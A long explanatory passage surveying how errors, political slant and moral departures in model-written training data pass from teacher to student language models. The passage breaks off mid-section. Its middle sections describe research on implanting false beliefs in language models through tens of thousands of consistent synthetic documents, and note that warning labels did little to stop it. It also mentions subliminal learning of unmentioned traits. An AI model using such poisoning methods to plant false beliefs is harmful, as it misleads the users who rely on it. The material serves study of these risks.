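# How errors, opinions and values in model-written training data pass to other models

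## Text written by models and how other models are trained on it

A language model is a computer program that continues text by assigning a probability to every word that might come next, picking one, and repeating. Developers build it by adjusting its parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, until its predictions fit a very large body of existing text. Until a few years ago, people wrote almost all of that text, but language models now write a good deal of it. Model-written text used for training is called synthetic data. The model that writes the text is called the teacher, and the model that trains on it is called the student.

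The most obvious reason to train models on model-written text is that it costs less than human work. *Synthetic Data Generation Using Large Language Models* (Nadăs, Diosan and Tomescu, 2025) cites an early comparison on film reviews. Human workers labelled 3,000 sentences for $221 to $300, while GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, produced 3,000 examples for $14.37. However, a classifier trained on 6,000 of the GPT-3 examples reached only 76% accuracy, while one trained on 3,000 human examples reached 88%. The survey lists factual inaccuracy and amplified bias among the risks of the method.

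### What the training loss measures

Before training, software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position $t$ the model assigns a probability to the token that actually comes next, given the prompt $x$ and the tokens $y_{<t}$ that precede it. The loss, the number that training pushes down, is

$$L = -\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

A token adds about 0.01 to the loss if the model gave it a probability of 0.99, and about 4.6 if the model gave it 0.01. The training algorithm calculates how a small change in each parameter would alter the total loss, then moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026) describes the same goal as finding the parameters that make the whole training corpus most probable.

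The formula depends only on the text and the model's predictions of it, so it has no term for truth or fairness. Suppose a teacher writes many documents about a bridge that opened in 1932, and gives the year correctly in 70% of them and as 1933 in the rest. A student that reproduces this 70/30 split has an average loss of 0.61 at that point in the text, while a student that puts 99% on the correct year has an average loss of 1.39. Training therefore pushes the more accurate student towards the teacher's error rate. In general, if $q$ is the teacher's probabilities and $p$ is the student's, the expected loss equals the entropy of $q$, which the student cannot change, plus a measure of the distance between $q$ and $p$ that is zero only when the two are identical. The same is true when the teacher's text contains a political slant or callous advice.

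A model has limited capacity and must generalise, which can favour the truth in some conditions. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small models from scratch on mathematical problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that only copied frequencies would give the correct solution 50% of the probability. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave it 59%. When all the errors followed one consistent false rule, the figure was 48.8%, which amounts to no preference because the false answers were slightly shorter and shorter strings get more probability. Smaller models showed no preference for the truth even over random errors. The study covered only tiny models doing school mathematics, and the correct answer was favoured over one other false rule, so consistency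 does not always remove the preference for truth. The difference between random and consistent errors matters for synthetic data because a teacher model with a fixed misconception will tend to repeat the same mistake.

A model may also track truth because doing so helps it predict text. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) uses a toy setting where statements come in pairs, and both statements in a pair are either true or random. A model that can detect from the first statement whether the pair is reliable will predict the second one better and so have a lower loss. The same ability would help it continue an unreliable document unreliably. *PretrainRL* (2026) identifies the imbalance between common and rare facts in training data as a primary source of hallucinations, which are confident false statements.

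### Pretraining, fine-tuning and LoRA

Developers usually train models in stages. The first and longest, pretraining, uses trillions of tokens of general text and gives the model its grammar and most of its knowledge. Fine-tuning then continues the training on a smaller, chosen dataset, such as questions paired with good answers, so that the model responds to requests instead of continuing them. The loss is the same, though developers often compute it only on the answer's tokens. At this stage, a teacher can also grade several candidate answers, and the developer trains the student towards those with the highest grades.

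Many experiments on synthetic data use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a form of fine-tuning that takes fewer computing resources than full fine-tuning. A model stores most of its parameters in large tables of numbers, or matrices. LoRA keeps each original matrix $W$ fixed and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product $BA$ is added to $W$. For a matrix of 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA adjusts about 131,000, less than 1% as many, if the shorter side of each thin matrix is 16.

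### How model-written text enters training

Developers can have a teacher model write questions and answers. *It's All Training* (2026) describes SYNTH, a public dataset of almost 80 billion tokens in eight languages that the company PleIAs and its academic partners built this way, starting from 58,698 Wikipedia articles. One model, a LoRA adaptation of Google's Gemma 3, wrote questions about each passage. A second model, which could see the passage, wrote the answers and the reasoning behind them. About a fifth of the questions call for a refusal, a correction or a hedge, since a dataset in which every question has a confident answer would train the student always to give one. The students went through no separate fine-tuning, because the questions and answers were already in the pretraining text. PleIAs trained both writing models on examples from a further teacher, a leading commercial-grade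 model.

Far larger amounts come from rephrasing, in which a developer has a model rewrite a web page as a list of frequently asked questions, a table, a tutorial or a mathematical word problem. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained on 17 trillion tokens drawn from a mix of 20 trillion. The data company DatologyAI generated over 8 trillion synthetic tokens for the mix, about 6.5 trillion of them by rephrasing web documents. The rewriting model need not be strong. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) compared rewriters of different sizes. Models trained on text from a 1-billion-parameter rewriter averaged 15.3 on twelve benchmarks, against 14.8 for those trained on text from a 27-billion-parameter rewriter. These scores give a developer little reason to pay for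 the larger rewriter, but a benchmark average does not show which false statements a small rewriter introduced.

Teacher models also write documents from only a topic. Microsoft trained its Phi-1.5 model mostly on synthetic textbooks of this sort. Such documents are harder to check than rephrased ones because there is no original to compare them with.

Distillation means training a student on a teacher's outputs to give a weaker or smaller model some of a stronger one's abilities. It overlaps with the methods above but is distinguished by this purpose. A developer who holds the teacher's parameters can train the student on the teacher's full set of probabilities for each next token. An outside company usually gets only the text, but that can be enough. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, describes a project found in a review of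 Chinese technical documents. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University picked about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had a second OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train an Alibaba model.

Distillation has become a diplomatic dispute between the United States and China. On September 8, 2026, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of distilling American models on an industrial scale. According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*, the companies had used billions of tokens across millions of exchanges since at least late 2024, and DeepSeek had used Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok to generate synthetic training data. When American officials raised the matter at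 a meeting in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials replied that distillation is a standard technique of AI development. The three US agencies accept that it is common in legitimate research. AsiaOne notes that it is not illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the training of competing models in their terms of use. A developer who trains a student model on another company's model in this way did not set the teacher's standards and cannot inspect how the teacher acquired them.

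The remaining source is the web, where model-written text is unlabeled. Developers build much of their pretraining data from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 24% of its pages with a usable amount of text contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, and 32.8% of the pages solely in English. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) puts the figure for English pages in July at 10%, rising to over a third among pages published since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Both teams used the same detection software. Bestvater and colleagues counted the pages it flagged, while Visokay and colleagues added a second detector for English and corrected for false alarms and misses. It is unclear how much of the gap this correction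 explains, and the true share for English could be some way from either number. The share is lowest on government and university sites, at around 6% in the higher estimate. A share of pages also doesn't translate directly into a share of training tokens, because developers filter the archive before they use it.

Developers choose part of a training set's synthetic share, the fraction that models wrote, but nobody has counted the rest. The chosen part varies widely. In *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), the best mixture had about 12.5% synthetic text for a model with 3 billion parameters and about 25% for one with 6 billion. Niklaus and colleagues used half by default, and the SYNTH dataset is entirely synthetic.

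### Factual errors, opinions and moral departures

Model-written text can have different kinds of problems, which need different checks. A factual error is a false statement that someone can check against a source, such as "The Peace of Westphalia was signed in 1658." The treaties are dated 1648, which is enough to settle the question.

An opinionated statement is a claim on which informed people differ because it rests on taste, politics or values, such as "Every large city should close its centre to cars." Two people can agree on every traffic count and air-quality reading and still disagree about this claim because they weigh clean air against convenience differently. A grader can record which side a text takes but has no source by which to mark it wrong. Asking for balance does not solve this, since someone must first decide which positions to include and how much space to give each.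 Training sets normally contain opinionated documents, and a single one is not a fault. A problem arises when a teacher model writes a million documents and most of them lean the same way, which checking each document separately will not reveal.

A moral departure is advice or judgement that breaks the moral standard the developer set for the model. Suppose a user writes that a shop has refunded a purchase twice, and the model replies, "Keep the money, they will never notice." The reply is at fault because it conflicts with a developer's rule, such as one against encouraging dishonesty, even though the shop may well never notice. A grader can check the reply against that rule, somewhat like an answer key, but the rule is specific to that developer. Another developer who wants dialogue for a crime novel might accept the same line.

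### Three routes to the student

In the simplest kind of transfer, the student learns the statement itself. Training raises the probability of "1658" after a mention of the treaty, and the student later gives that date to a user who asks. It learns the opinion about cars the same way.

A student model can also learn something more general from the statement. A few thousand answers that advise keeping the money might change only its advice about refunds. But the model uses the same parameters in many contexts, so a change that makes dishonest advice more probable for refunds can also make it more probable for tax returns and job applications, which do not appear in the training text. Someone reading the text would see the bad answers but could not tell from them how widely the training will affect the model's advice.

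A student model may also pick up a trait that its training text never mentions, an effect that researchers call subliminal learning. The training loss covers every token, including choices between equally good words or between numbers that carry no meaning for a human reader. The student learns these choices along with the content, and if they vary with the teacher's traits, it may acquire a trait by learning those choices.

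People judge the danger differently depending on which route they think matters most. Some think a student model learns its teacher's errors by training on text that contains them. Others think the text is safe to train on once a developer has checked it and removed or rewritten what is wrong. Still others think some traits pass through text that is correct and neutral, so checking the content would not catch them.

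## How often model-written text is false, opinionated or morally off

Researchers have measured factual error rates from about 6% to about 40% in model-written text, while opinions and moral judgements are harder to count. Much of the variation in error rates comes from what the researchers counted. A model makes fewer mistakes when it rewrites an encyclopedia article than when it answers an obscure question from memory, and grading whole documents gives a higher error rate than grading single sentences.

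### Documents written for pretraining

*Continually self-improving AI*, a Stanford dissertation by Zitong Yang, contains an audit of synthetic pretraining documents that first appeared in *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (2025). Yang paired web pages on related subjects and trained a 3-billion-parameter teacher model to write the second page of a pair when given the first. The teacher then used existing pages to write new ones rather than paraphrases. A page about one football transfer might lead to a page about another, for which the teacher had to fill in the names, dates and fees from its own parameters. Yang filtered the new pages for repetition but not for accuracy.

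An LLM judge (a language model used as a grader) then sorted 10,000 documents from each of three sources: ordinary web text, the synthetic documents for a training run of 200 billion tokens, and those for a run of one trillion tokens.

| Documents | No checkable claims | No error found | Error found | Errors among checkable documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 31.44% | 66.74% | 1.81% | 2.6% |
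| Synthetic, 200-billion-token run | 34.43% | 50.47% | 15.09% | 23.0% |
| Synthetic, trillion-token run | 31.91% | 59.43% | 8.65% | 12.7% |

The last column gives the share of documents with a factual error among those that make checkable claims. For the smaller run it is 15.09 / (15.09 + 50.47), or 23%. By this measure, synthetic documents were about nine times as likely as web pages to contain an error in the smaller run and about five times as likely in the larger one. Yang attributes the improvement to the larger run's teacher having learned from 50 billion tokens of web text instead of 10 billion.

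The judge gave one verdict per document, so a page with a single wrong date counts the same as a page that is wrong throughout. It had no source to check the document against, so it could easily miss errors on obscure subjects. It could also flag true statements. One synthetic article about glue says the owner of the UHU brand is in the Netherlands. The dissertation's list of errors for that article includes a correction saying that UHU is based in Germany, which does not contradict the text. False alarms probably don't explain the gap, though, because the judge flagged fewer than 2% of the web pages.

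The documents with no checkable claims include opinion pieces, private diaries and pages about unknown people. One synthetic blog post is about an aunt who is saddened by her own death. The audit does not count this as an error because there is nothing to check it against.

### Text written from a source

Yang found a much lower rate when a stronger teacher had a text to work from. GPT-4-turbo wrote about how the people, places and ideas in 265 articles and short books relate to one another. The researchers labelled 150 random sentences by hand and judged 53% of them subjective. The source supported 94.4% of the rest, with a 95% confidence interval of 88.9% to 98.6% because the sample was small. Supported sentences aren't necessarily true. For example, the collection includes science fiction, and a sentence that accurately reports a story's plot counts as supported.

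A larger project had a similar error rate. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AFCS*, used Qwen3-30B-A3B, an Alibaba model, to extract 312.7 million single facts from about 6.7 million Wikipedia articles. They checked the facts extracted from 500 articles and found that 94.1% were correct. If that rate held for the whole collection, about 18 million facts would be wrong.

Rewriting also loses information. Wang and colleagues tested WRAP, an established rephrasing method, and found that it kept only 61% of the facts in articles containing 100 or more. They also examined 200 facts that such methods had dropped. The rewrites often left out minor people, places and individual table rows, and often reduced exact dates to a year. These losses don't make the text false, but they leave a student model with even less text about rare facts, which are the ones models most often get wrong.

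### Answers from memory

Error rates are highest when a model answers questions without a source. In *Synthetic Data Generation with Large Language Models for Personalized Community Question Answering* (Braga, Raganato and colleagues, 2024), three models answered questions from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. The researchers checked the answers to 100 questions by hand and found that Microsoft's Phi-3-mini was wrong on 41%, GPT-3.5 on 36% and Phi-3-medium on 35%. A hundred questions are too few to rank the three models, and all three are far behind current ones.

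Current models store more facts in their parameters, but they differ widely in how they respond when they lack one. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with AA-Omniscience, a set of hard factual questions that a model may decline to answer. The guess rate, which the firm calls the hallucination rate, is the share of questions not answered correctly on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of declining. In October 2026, in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*, the firm reported a guess rate of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. In November, in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...*, it reported 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

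A guess rate is not an error rate. If a model answers a share $a$ of the questions correctly and has a guess rate of $g$, the share of all questions that it answers wrongly is

$$(1 - a)\,g.$$

Earlier in 2026, a tiny model called MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest guess rate in the Artificial Analysis results, 1%, so it answered at most 1% of the questions wrongly. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 67%, and a net score of 43 (right answers minus wrong ones), which means it answered about 24% of the questions wrongly. MiniCPM5-1B gave far fewer false answers despite knowing far less, because it declined nearly every question it could not answer.

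A guess rate measured on questions is also hard to apply to training documents. A model can decline to answer a question, but a teacher model halfway through a biography has to put something after "born in" or avoid the subject.

### Why the rates cannot be compared directly

These studies report rates per document, per sentence, per extracted fact, per answer, or per question that a model failed, and the choice of unit can reverse a comparison. If 5.6% of checkable sentences are unsupported, as in the GPT-4-turbo sample, and the errors are independent, a document with ten checkable sentences has a 44% chance of containing at least one error, since $1 - 0.944^{10} \approx 0.44$. Graded per document, GPT-4-turbo's text would look worse than the pages from the 3-billion-parameter teacher, though it very probably isn't.

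The subjects also differ. AA-Omniscience uses deliberately hard questions, while web pages mostly cover what people like to write about. A researcher who looks up each answer will also catch errors that an LLM judge misses. Comparisons within one study are more trustworthy because the grader and the sample stay the same.

### What raises the error rate

In one such comparison, Yang gave GPT-4 multiple-choice questions about the same 265 articles and books, most of them obscure. GPT-4 answered 51% correctly without the text and 86% with it, where random guessing would give 25%. GPT-3.5 improved from 45% to 73%.

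A teacher makes errors on rare subjects because it was trained on too little text about them to give one answer a high probability. Suppose it assigns 97% probability to the correct birth year of a president, but only 30% to that of a minor footballer, with the rest spread over nearby years. Developers who want varied text have the teacher draw each word at random according to these probabilities. The footballer's birth year will then be wrong in about seven documents out of ten, but worded as confidently as the president's.

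Weak teacher models have this problem on more subjects. In Yang's audit, the teacher trained on a fifth as much web text produced nearly twice as many documents with errors.

A question can also presuppose something false. *Under the Surface* (Das, de Langis and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a question about whether people in Korea under Japanese rule watched a lot of *Iron Chef*. Japanese rule ended in 1945, and the show started in 1993. GPT-4 answered no, while Dolly, a weaker model, replied that people had watched a Korean version. A GPT model that graded the two answers preferred Dolly's. Teacher models that produce synthetic data often write the questions and grade the answers as well, so a false premise can get through every stage. This is one reason to include questions that call for a correction, as PleIAs did in its SYNTH dataset.

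Questions that call for a specific answer can also lead models to give a false one. One StackExchange user in the study by Braga and colleagues was trying to remember a film, probably Italian, in which a cartoonist slowly turns into an animated character. A human reply named an Italian film from 1991. None of the three models found it, but all of them named a film. Phi-3-mini suggested *Life Is Beautiful*, and in one version of its answer added that the plot involves no such transformation. Phi-3-medium chose *Lucky and Zorba*, which it dated to 1998 in two answers and 2005 in another. GPT-3.5 at one point offered *Il lupo perde il pelo*, with an English title and a release date of 1987. That phrase is an Italian saying about a wolf losing its fur, and there is no known film of that name.

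Asking for more detail can have the same effect. Yang had several models summarise articles from memory, at two lengths. An 8-billion-parameter model trained directly on the articles made more false claims in its longer summaries and covered hardly any more of the main points. When the same model was trained on a much larger synthetic corpus written by GPT-4-turbo, its longer summaries added mostly true claims. Asking for length seems to add the most errors when a model has little more information to add.

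Developers may also train this habit into their models. Artificial Analysis (2025) points out that tests with no penalty for wrong answers encourage guessing. If a right answer scores one point and anything else scores zero, a guess with a 10% chance of being right gains 0.1 points on average, while declining to answer gains nothing. If a wrong answer loses a point, the same guess loses 0.8 points on average, and guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more likely right than wrong. When the firm introduced its AA-Omniscience benchmark in November 2025, all but three of the models it tested gave more wrong answers than right ones.

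### Political slant in generated news

In *Quantifying Generative Media Bias*, Trhlik and Stenetorp (2024) measured which way model-written news articles lean politically. They started with 2,100 human-written articles, each with a summary by a journalist or editor. In separate requests, they asked each of nine models to write an ordinary news article, a left-wing article and a right-wing article from every summary. This produced 56,700 articles.

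Two trained classifiers then estimated the probability that each article was right-wing or left-wing. One tended to err towards the left and the other towards the right, so the researchers averaged their results. They defined the slant of an article as $P_{\text{right}} - P_{\text{left}}$, and the shift as the slant of the generated article minus that of the human one. If a human article scores 0.1 and the generated version scores −0.2, the shift is −0.3, so the model moved the story to the left.

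Base models, which have had only pretraining, stayed near the centre and leaned slightly left. Most of the instruction-tuned models, which have also been fine-tuned to follow requests, shifted clearly to the left even when the request was neutral. GPT-4 had the strongest slant, followed by GPT-3.5 and Llama 2-Chat, but Google's Gemma Instruct stayed mostly neutral whatever the request. Requests for left-wing articles moved the text noticeably, while requests for right-wing ones mostly brought it back only to the centre.

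Llama 2 and Llama 2-Chat share their pretraining, as do the two versions of Mistral, so the difference probably comes from fine-tuning. The wording of the prompts could also have had some effect, since the base models received the start of a text to continue and the tuned models received an instruction. The tuned models matter more for synthetic data, because a developer usually needs a teacher that follows instructions.

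Trhlik and Stenetorp repeated the grading with five language models as judges and got broadly the same pattern. But the judges had slants too. Llama 2-Chat tended to classify articles as right-wing, especially its own. When GPT-3.5 classified a set of real news articles as left, centre or right, it agreed with the labels only 59.8% of the time. A developer who uses one model to check another's text for balance has the same problem.

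A generated article can also count as a large shift to the left without being left-wing, for example if the human article was well to the right and the generated version is at the exact centre. The study covers English-language news, mostly from American outlets, and its newest models date from early 2024. It is good evidence that fine-tuning can give a model a consistent slant, but a developer cannot use it to determine how far a current teacher leans, or in which direction.

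### Moral judgements

To measure moral departures, researchers can use human answers in place of a developer's standard, putting the same question to people and to a model and counting the disagreements. Das and colleagues made such comparisons, and two of their examples show why the count is hard to interpret. One item was about how widely people believe that it is wrong to be racist. The human label was that people occasionally believe this, while the GPT model's label was that the belief is common. In the other, the human label for a vulgar greeting was "not offensive", and the model's was "maybe". Both count as disagreements, but neither of the model's answers would trouble most developers, and its first seems closer to the truth than the human label.

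People also disagree about moral questions. Das and colleagues found that models tend to miss minority perspectives, so a model could match the majority on every question and still misrepresent what people think. A developer can instead grade a sample of the teacher's answers against the developer's own rules, without comparing them to people's answers.

The sample would have to be large. If one answer in a thousand gave advice that breaks the developer's rules, a training set of a million answers would contain about a thousand bad ones. A sample of 150, the number of sentences that Yang's team labelled, would have an 86% chance of containing none of them. The developer would need to check about 3,000 answers to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

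## The case that models learn the errors written in their training text

A student model trained on text with these error rates should repeat some of the errors, because the training loss does not distinguish true statements from false ones. If so, the student should make errors on the same subjects as its training text, and more often than the same model without that training. It should not make those errors if it is trained on corrected text instead.

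### A false claim traced from teacher to student

Hosen (2025), in *Fine-Tuning a 7B Advisor on Free-Tier GPUs*, traced errors in a chatbot for people who want to study abroad. Gemini 1.0 Pro, an early Google model, wrote 2,676 conversations between an applicant and an adviser. Hosen used LoRA to fine-tune Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 2,274 of them and kept the rest for testing. Scripts checked the conversations for format, length and duplicates, but nothing checked the facts. The questions came from templates filled with random countries, degrees and universities, so Gemini answered some questions about things that do not exist, such as a master's in data science at Harvard Medical School.

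Hosen then asked both the original Mistral and the fine-tuned one 50 of the held-out questions. A Claude model compared the answers without being told which model wrote each one. It rated the original's answer better on 46% of the questions and the fine-tuned model's on 18%, and rated the rest as ties. The original declined or hedged on only two of the 50 questions and the fine-tuned model on one, so the original's lead did not come from avoiding hard questions.

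The judge gave the two models different accuracy scores on 18 questions, and the original model scored higher on 16 of them. Hosen checked the most sensitive of these against government and university sources. The fine-tuned model had made a false claim on four questions where the original had made none. Hosen then searched the training conversations for similar errors.

| Subject | Gemini's training text | Fine-tuned Mistral's answer | Correct answer |
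|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare in Australia | Overseas students may be eligible after 12 months | They are eligible after at least six months | They are generally not eligible |
| Medical degrees | Entry requirements for a "Bachelor of Medicine" at Oxford, a label from the template | Admission steps for a "Bachelor of Medicine" at Stanford | Stanford has no undergraduate medical degree |
| Scholarships for Brazilians in Bangladesh | Commonwealth Scholarships include Brazil | Several named scholarships that do not seem to exist | Such scholarships are uncommon, and Brazil is not in the Commonwealth |
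| Harvard Medical School | Invented requirements for a master's degree that does not exist | All applicants must submit GRE scores | The school requires a different test, the MCAT |

The Medicare claim is the closest match. Medicare is Australia's public health insurance, and overseas students must normally hold private cover to meet their visa conditions. A student who followed the chatbot's advice could drop that cover and breach those conditions. The original Mistral answered this question correctly, so fine-tuning replaced a correct answer with a false one. The fine-tuned model gave six months where the training answer gave twelve, which suggests it learned the false premise that living in Australia for long enough brings eligibility, not the exact sentence.

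Such errors were common in the training text. In a random sample of 40 of Gemini's answers, 11 (28%) contained a clearly false or invented claim, or 16 (40%) if less certain cases count. With so few answers, the true rate could be anywhere from 16% to 55%.

BERTScore, which rates how close an answer is in meaning to a reference answer, rose from 0.098 to 0.161 after fine-tuning, even though accuracy fell. A developer who looked only at BERTScore would have concluded that the chatbot had improved. The score rose because the references were Gemini's own answers to the held-out questions, and fine-tuning made Mistral's answers more like Gemini's in layout, tone and content, including Gemini's mistakes. If a reference contains the false Medicare claim, an answer that repeats the claim can score higher than a correct one.

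The study supports the view but does not prove it. The table matches types of error, and the Harvard match is loose because an invented requirement for a nonexistent degree is not very similar to a false claim about the GRE. Hosen fine-tuned one model once. A single judge family compared the models and estimated the error rate in the training text, so any bias it has would affect both results. The judge also determined which answers Hosen checked by hand. Above all, Hosen did not train a model on corrected conversations, which would have shown how many of the errors came from the false statements.

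The chatbot might instead have learned a style of answering. Gemini's conversations are full of specific requirements, names and deadlines, and a model that learns to write this way will include such details even when it doesn't know the correct ones. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023), which Hosen cites, similarly showed that models trained on a stronger model's answers picked up its style but not its factual accuracy. Learning a style could explain the invented scholarships, but it explains the Medicare error less well, since the training text contained the same false idea.

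### Documents that all assert one false fact

The evidence is stronger when researchers choose the false statement and then test whether the student has learned it. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) did this with 24 false facts in *Believe It or Not*. For safety research, they wanted a way to change what models treat as true, so they designed the training text to be as effective as possible.

For each fact, the researchers started with a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the fact is true, including invented evidence and consequences. A language model then listed kinds of document that might mention the fact, such as news articles and textbooks, came up with ideas for each kind, wrote the documents and revised them. This produced 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each and cost around $80. The researchers mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages and fine-tuned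 Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on the mixture with LoRA.

They tested the result in several ways. If the false fact was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, they asked the model about it directly, but also had it write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. In one test, they told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from first principles. In another, they had a second language model argue against the claim over four turns. Since a model could act on a claim without representing it as true, they also examined the model's internal activity.

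The fine-tuned models used most of the false facts in all of these tasks, and kept to them when challenged. One set of documents described a fictional researcher, Elena Marconi, who found that traders unconsciously place orders at prices based on the Fibonacci sequence. When asked to improve a trading algorithm, the fine-tuned model cited Marconi's research and built the effect into its code. It also recommended psychology courses for a finance degree on the same grounds. Other models used their false facts when answering in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, although all the documents were in English.

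Extra reasoning did not help much either. The researchers trained Qwen3-32B, which can reason at length before answering, on six of the false facts. They then had it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens and encouraged it to look for contradictions. It switched from one version of the fact to the other in at most 10% of cases.

Most of the false claims also resembled true ones in the models' internal activity. The researchers trained a simple classifier on this activity to tell true general-knowledge statements from false ones. It labelled most of the implanted claims as true, except for the most blatant falsehoods. A stricter test on a smaller model could still separate most of the claims from real knowledge, but not the most plausible ones.

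### Which false facts take hold

The result depended on how plausible the claim was. Slocum and colleagues sorted their facts into four groups:

- events after the model's training data ends, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025
- false versions of recent events within the training data, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson rejecting a move to the LIV tour in 2022
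- subtle technical errors, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane from the air
- egregious errors, such as gravity following an inverse cube law

Only the egregious false claims often failed to take hold. The model trained on the gravity claim used the false law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that contained it. The best predictor of success was the probability that the original model had given to the false answer in multiple-choice questions, with more likely answers taking hold more easily.

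This is a problem for synthetic data because a teacher's mistakes are usually plausible. A wrong date or an invented entry requirement conflicts with little else that the student has learned. Among models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, larger ones learned the false facts at least as readily as smaller ones in the same family.

The effect usually appeared between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens, and egregious facts needed more. For the more plausible facts, repeating far fewer different documents also worked. Documents worked better when they stated the claim clearly and agreed with one another. It made little difference whether they attributed the claim to famous institutions, invented ones or nobody. A wide variety of documents did not make the model more likely to repeat the claim when asked directly, but did make it much better at applying the claim elsewhere.

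These conditions are more extreme than those in most synthetic training sets. Half of the documents in each main experiment supported one false story, and a model had revised them to make the story consistent. An ordinary synthetic corpus contains mistakes about thousands of subjects, often alongside correct text about the same subjects. The experiments are therefore most relevant to a fixed misconception that a teacher repeats whenever the subject comes up, and less relevant to a footballer's birth year that the teacher guesses differently each time. Krestnikov's small models similarly favoured the truth over random errors but not over consistent ones.

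### Warnings on the documents

Slocum and colleagues also put a line at the top of each false document stating that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. In another version, they added a summary of which claims were untrue. Both warnings weakened the model's belief in the egregious facts but had little or no effect on its belief in the others. The model understood the warnings, since when asked whether such a document was trustworthy, it recognised that it was not.

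The training loss may explain this. A warning does not change the words that follow it, so the student still lowers its loss by predicting them. It could have learned to predict them only after a warning, but in these experiments it used the false claims even without one.

One kind of label did work when the researchers turned the documents into chats. Each chat started with an instruction that listed the false facts, called them false and told the model to pretend they were true. When the researchers removed the instruction after training, the model no longer gave the false answers. They suggest that the training had changed how the model plays a role but not its ordinary answers. The instruction was less effective on documents, so a developer who suspects that some synthetic documents are wrong can't rely on labelling them and would have to use a filter to remove or correct them.

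Models give up a false statement more easily when it comes from a prompt than when they learned it in training. When Slocum and colleagues gave the original model a persuasive prompt, it used the false fact in its work but often abandoned it when challenged. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to make models hold prompted facts as firmly as trained ones. They trained one model on documents about thousands of false facts, with each fact stated in a special field before its document, and then put new false facts in the field. The original model, Qwen3-8B, accepted a new fact without attributing it to the prompt in only 9% of its answers to simple questions. This rose to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000. Even so, the trained model gave way to objections more often than models trained on documents about that fact alone.

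Sutradhar and Roger also looked for signs that the models represented a claim as false internally even when their output didn't show it. They translated the numbers inside each model into the words those numbers made most likely, and counted words such as "false" and "incorrect". These words were common when a model trained on one false fact processed a different false fact, but not when it processed the one it was trained on. Training on a single false fact also made models worse at telling real people, places and things from invented ones.

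### Translation models inherit some errors and correct others

Distillation has been common in machine translation for years, and the errors there were not planted. In *Memorization Inheritance in Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation for Neural Machine Translation*, Dankers and Raunak (2025) trained a large teacher for five language pairs, using 12 to 48 million sentences with their existing translations. The teacher then translated the same sentences, and a smaller student trained on its versions. A baseline model of the same size as the student trained on the original translations, which provided the kind of comparison that Hosen lacked.

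The students translated better than the baselines overall, but they failed badly more often. They produced 31% more translations that repeat a phrase over and over, though the increase varied widely and did not appear for Polish to English. They were also 14% more likely to give the same translation for many unrelated sentences. Both failures are rare, so these increases affect few translations.

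The students had also memorised more. Sometimes a model could produce a whole memorised translation after reading three quarters or less of the source sentence. Among the translations that a model reproduced exactly, this was 57% more common in students than in baselines. Yet the students had seen only about 18% of the original translations, the ones the teacher had reproduced word for word.

However, students did better than both teachers and baselines on the worst training examples. One French sentence about a Canadian cheese was paired with a German sentence about a different cheese made from donkey's milk. The student still produced a recognisable translation of the French. It scored 0.62 on an automatic quality measure, while the teacher and the baseline both scored 0.47. Dankers and Raunak attribute part of this effect to the student's smaller size and part to distillation. The teacher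 had already replaced many bad translations with better ones, and the students seldom reproduced translations that the teacher had low confidence in.

This counts against the simplest version of the view, that a student copies whatever its training text contains. A mismatched sentence is a one-off mistake with no pattern to learn, and a small model has little room to memorise it. The students' extra failures show that distillation can still make some problems worse. Dankers and Raunak reduced these failures by briefly fine-tuning each teacher on examples that it translated confidently and almost perfectly. These teachers' students produced 59% fewer repetitive translations, with almost no change in overall quality.

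### Errors from learning true facts

A student can also become less accurate when every statement in its training text is true. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, using questions about facts from Wikipedia, such as the capital of a state. They asked the model each question 20 times, with different examples in the prompt, and counted a fact as known if every answer was right and unknown if none was. They then fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, and tested it on known facts that were not in the training set.

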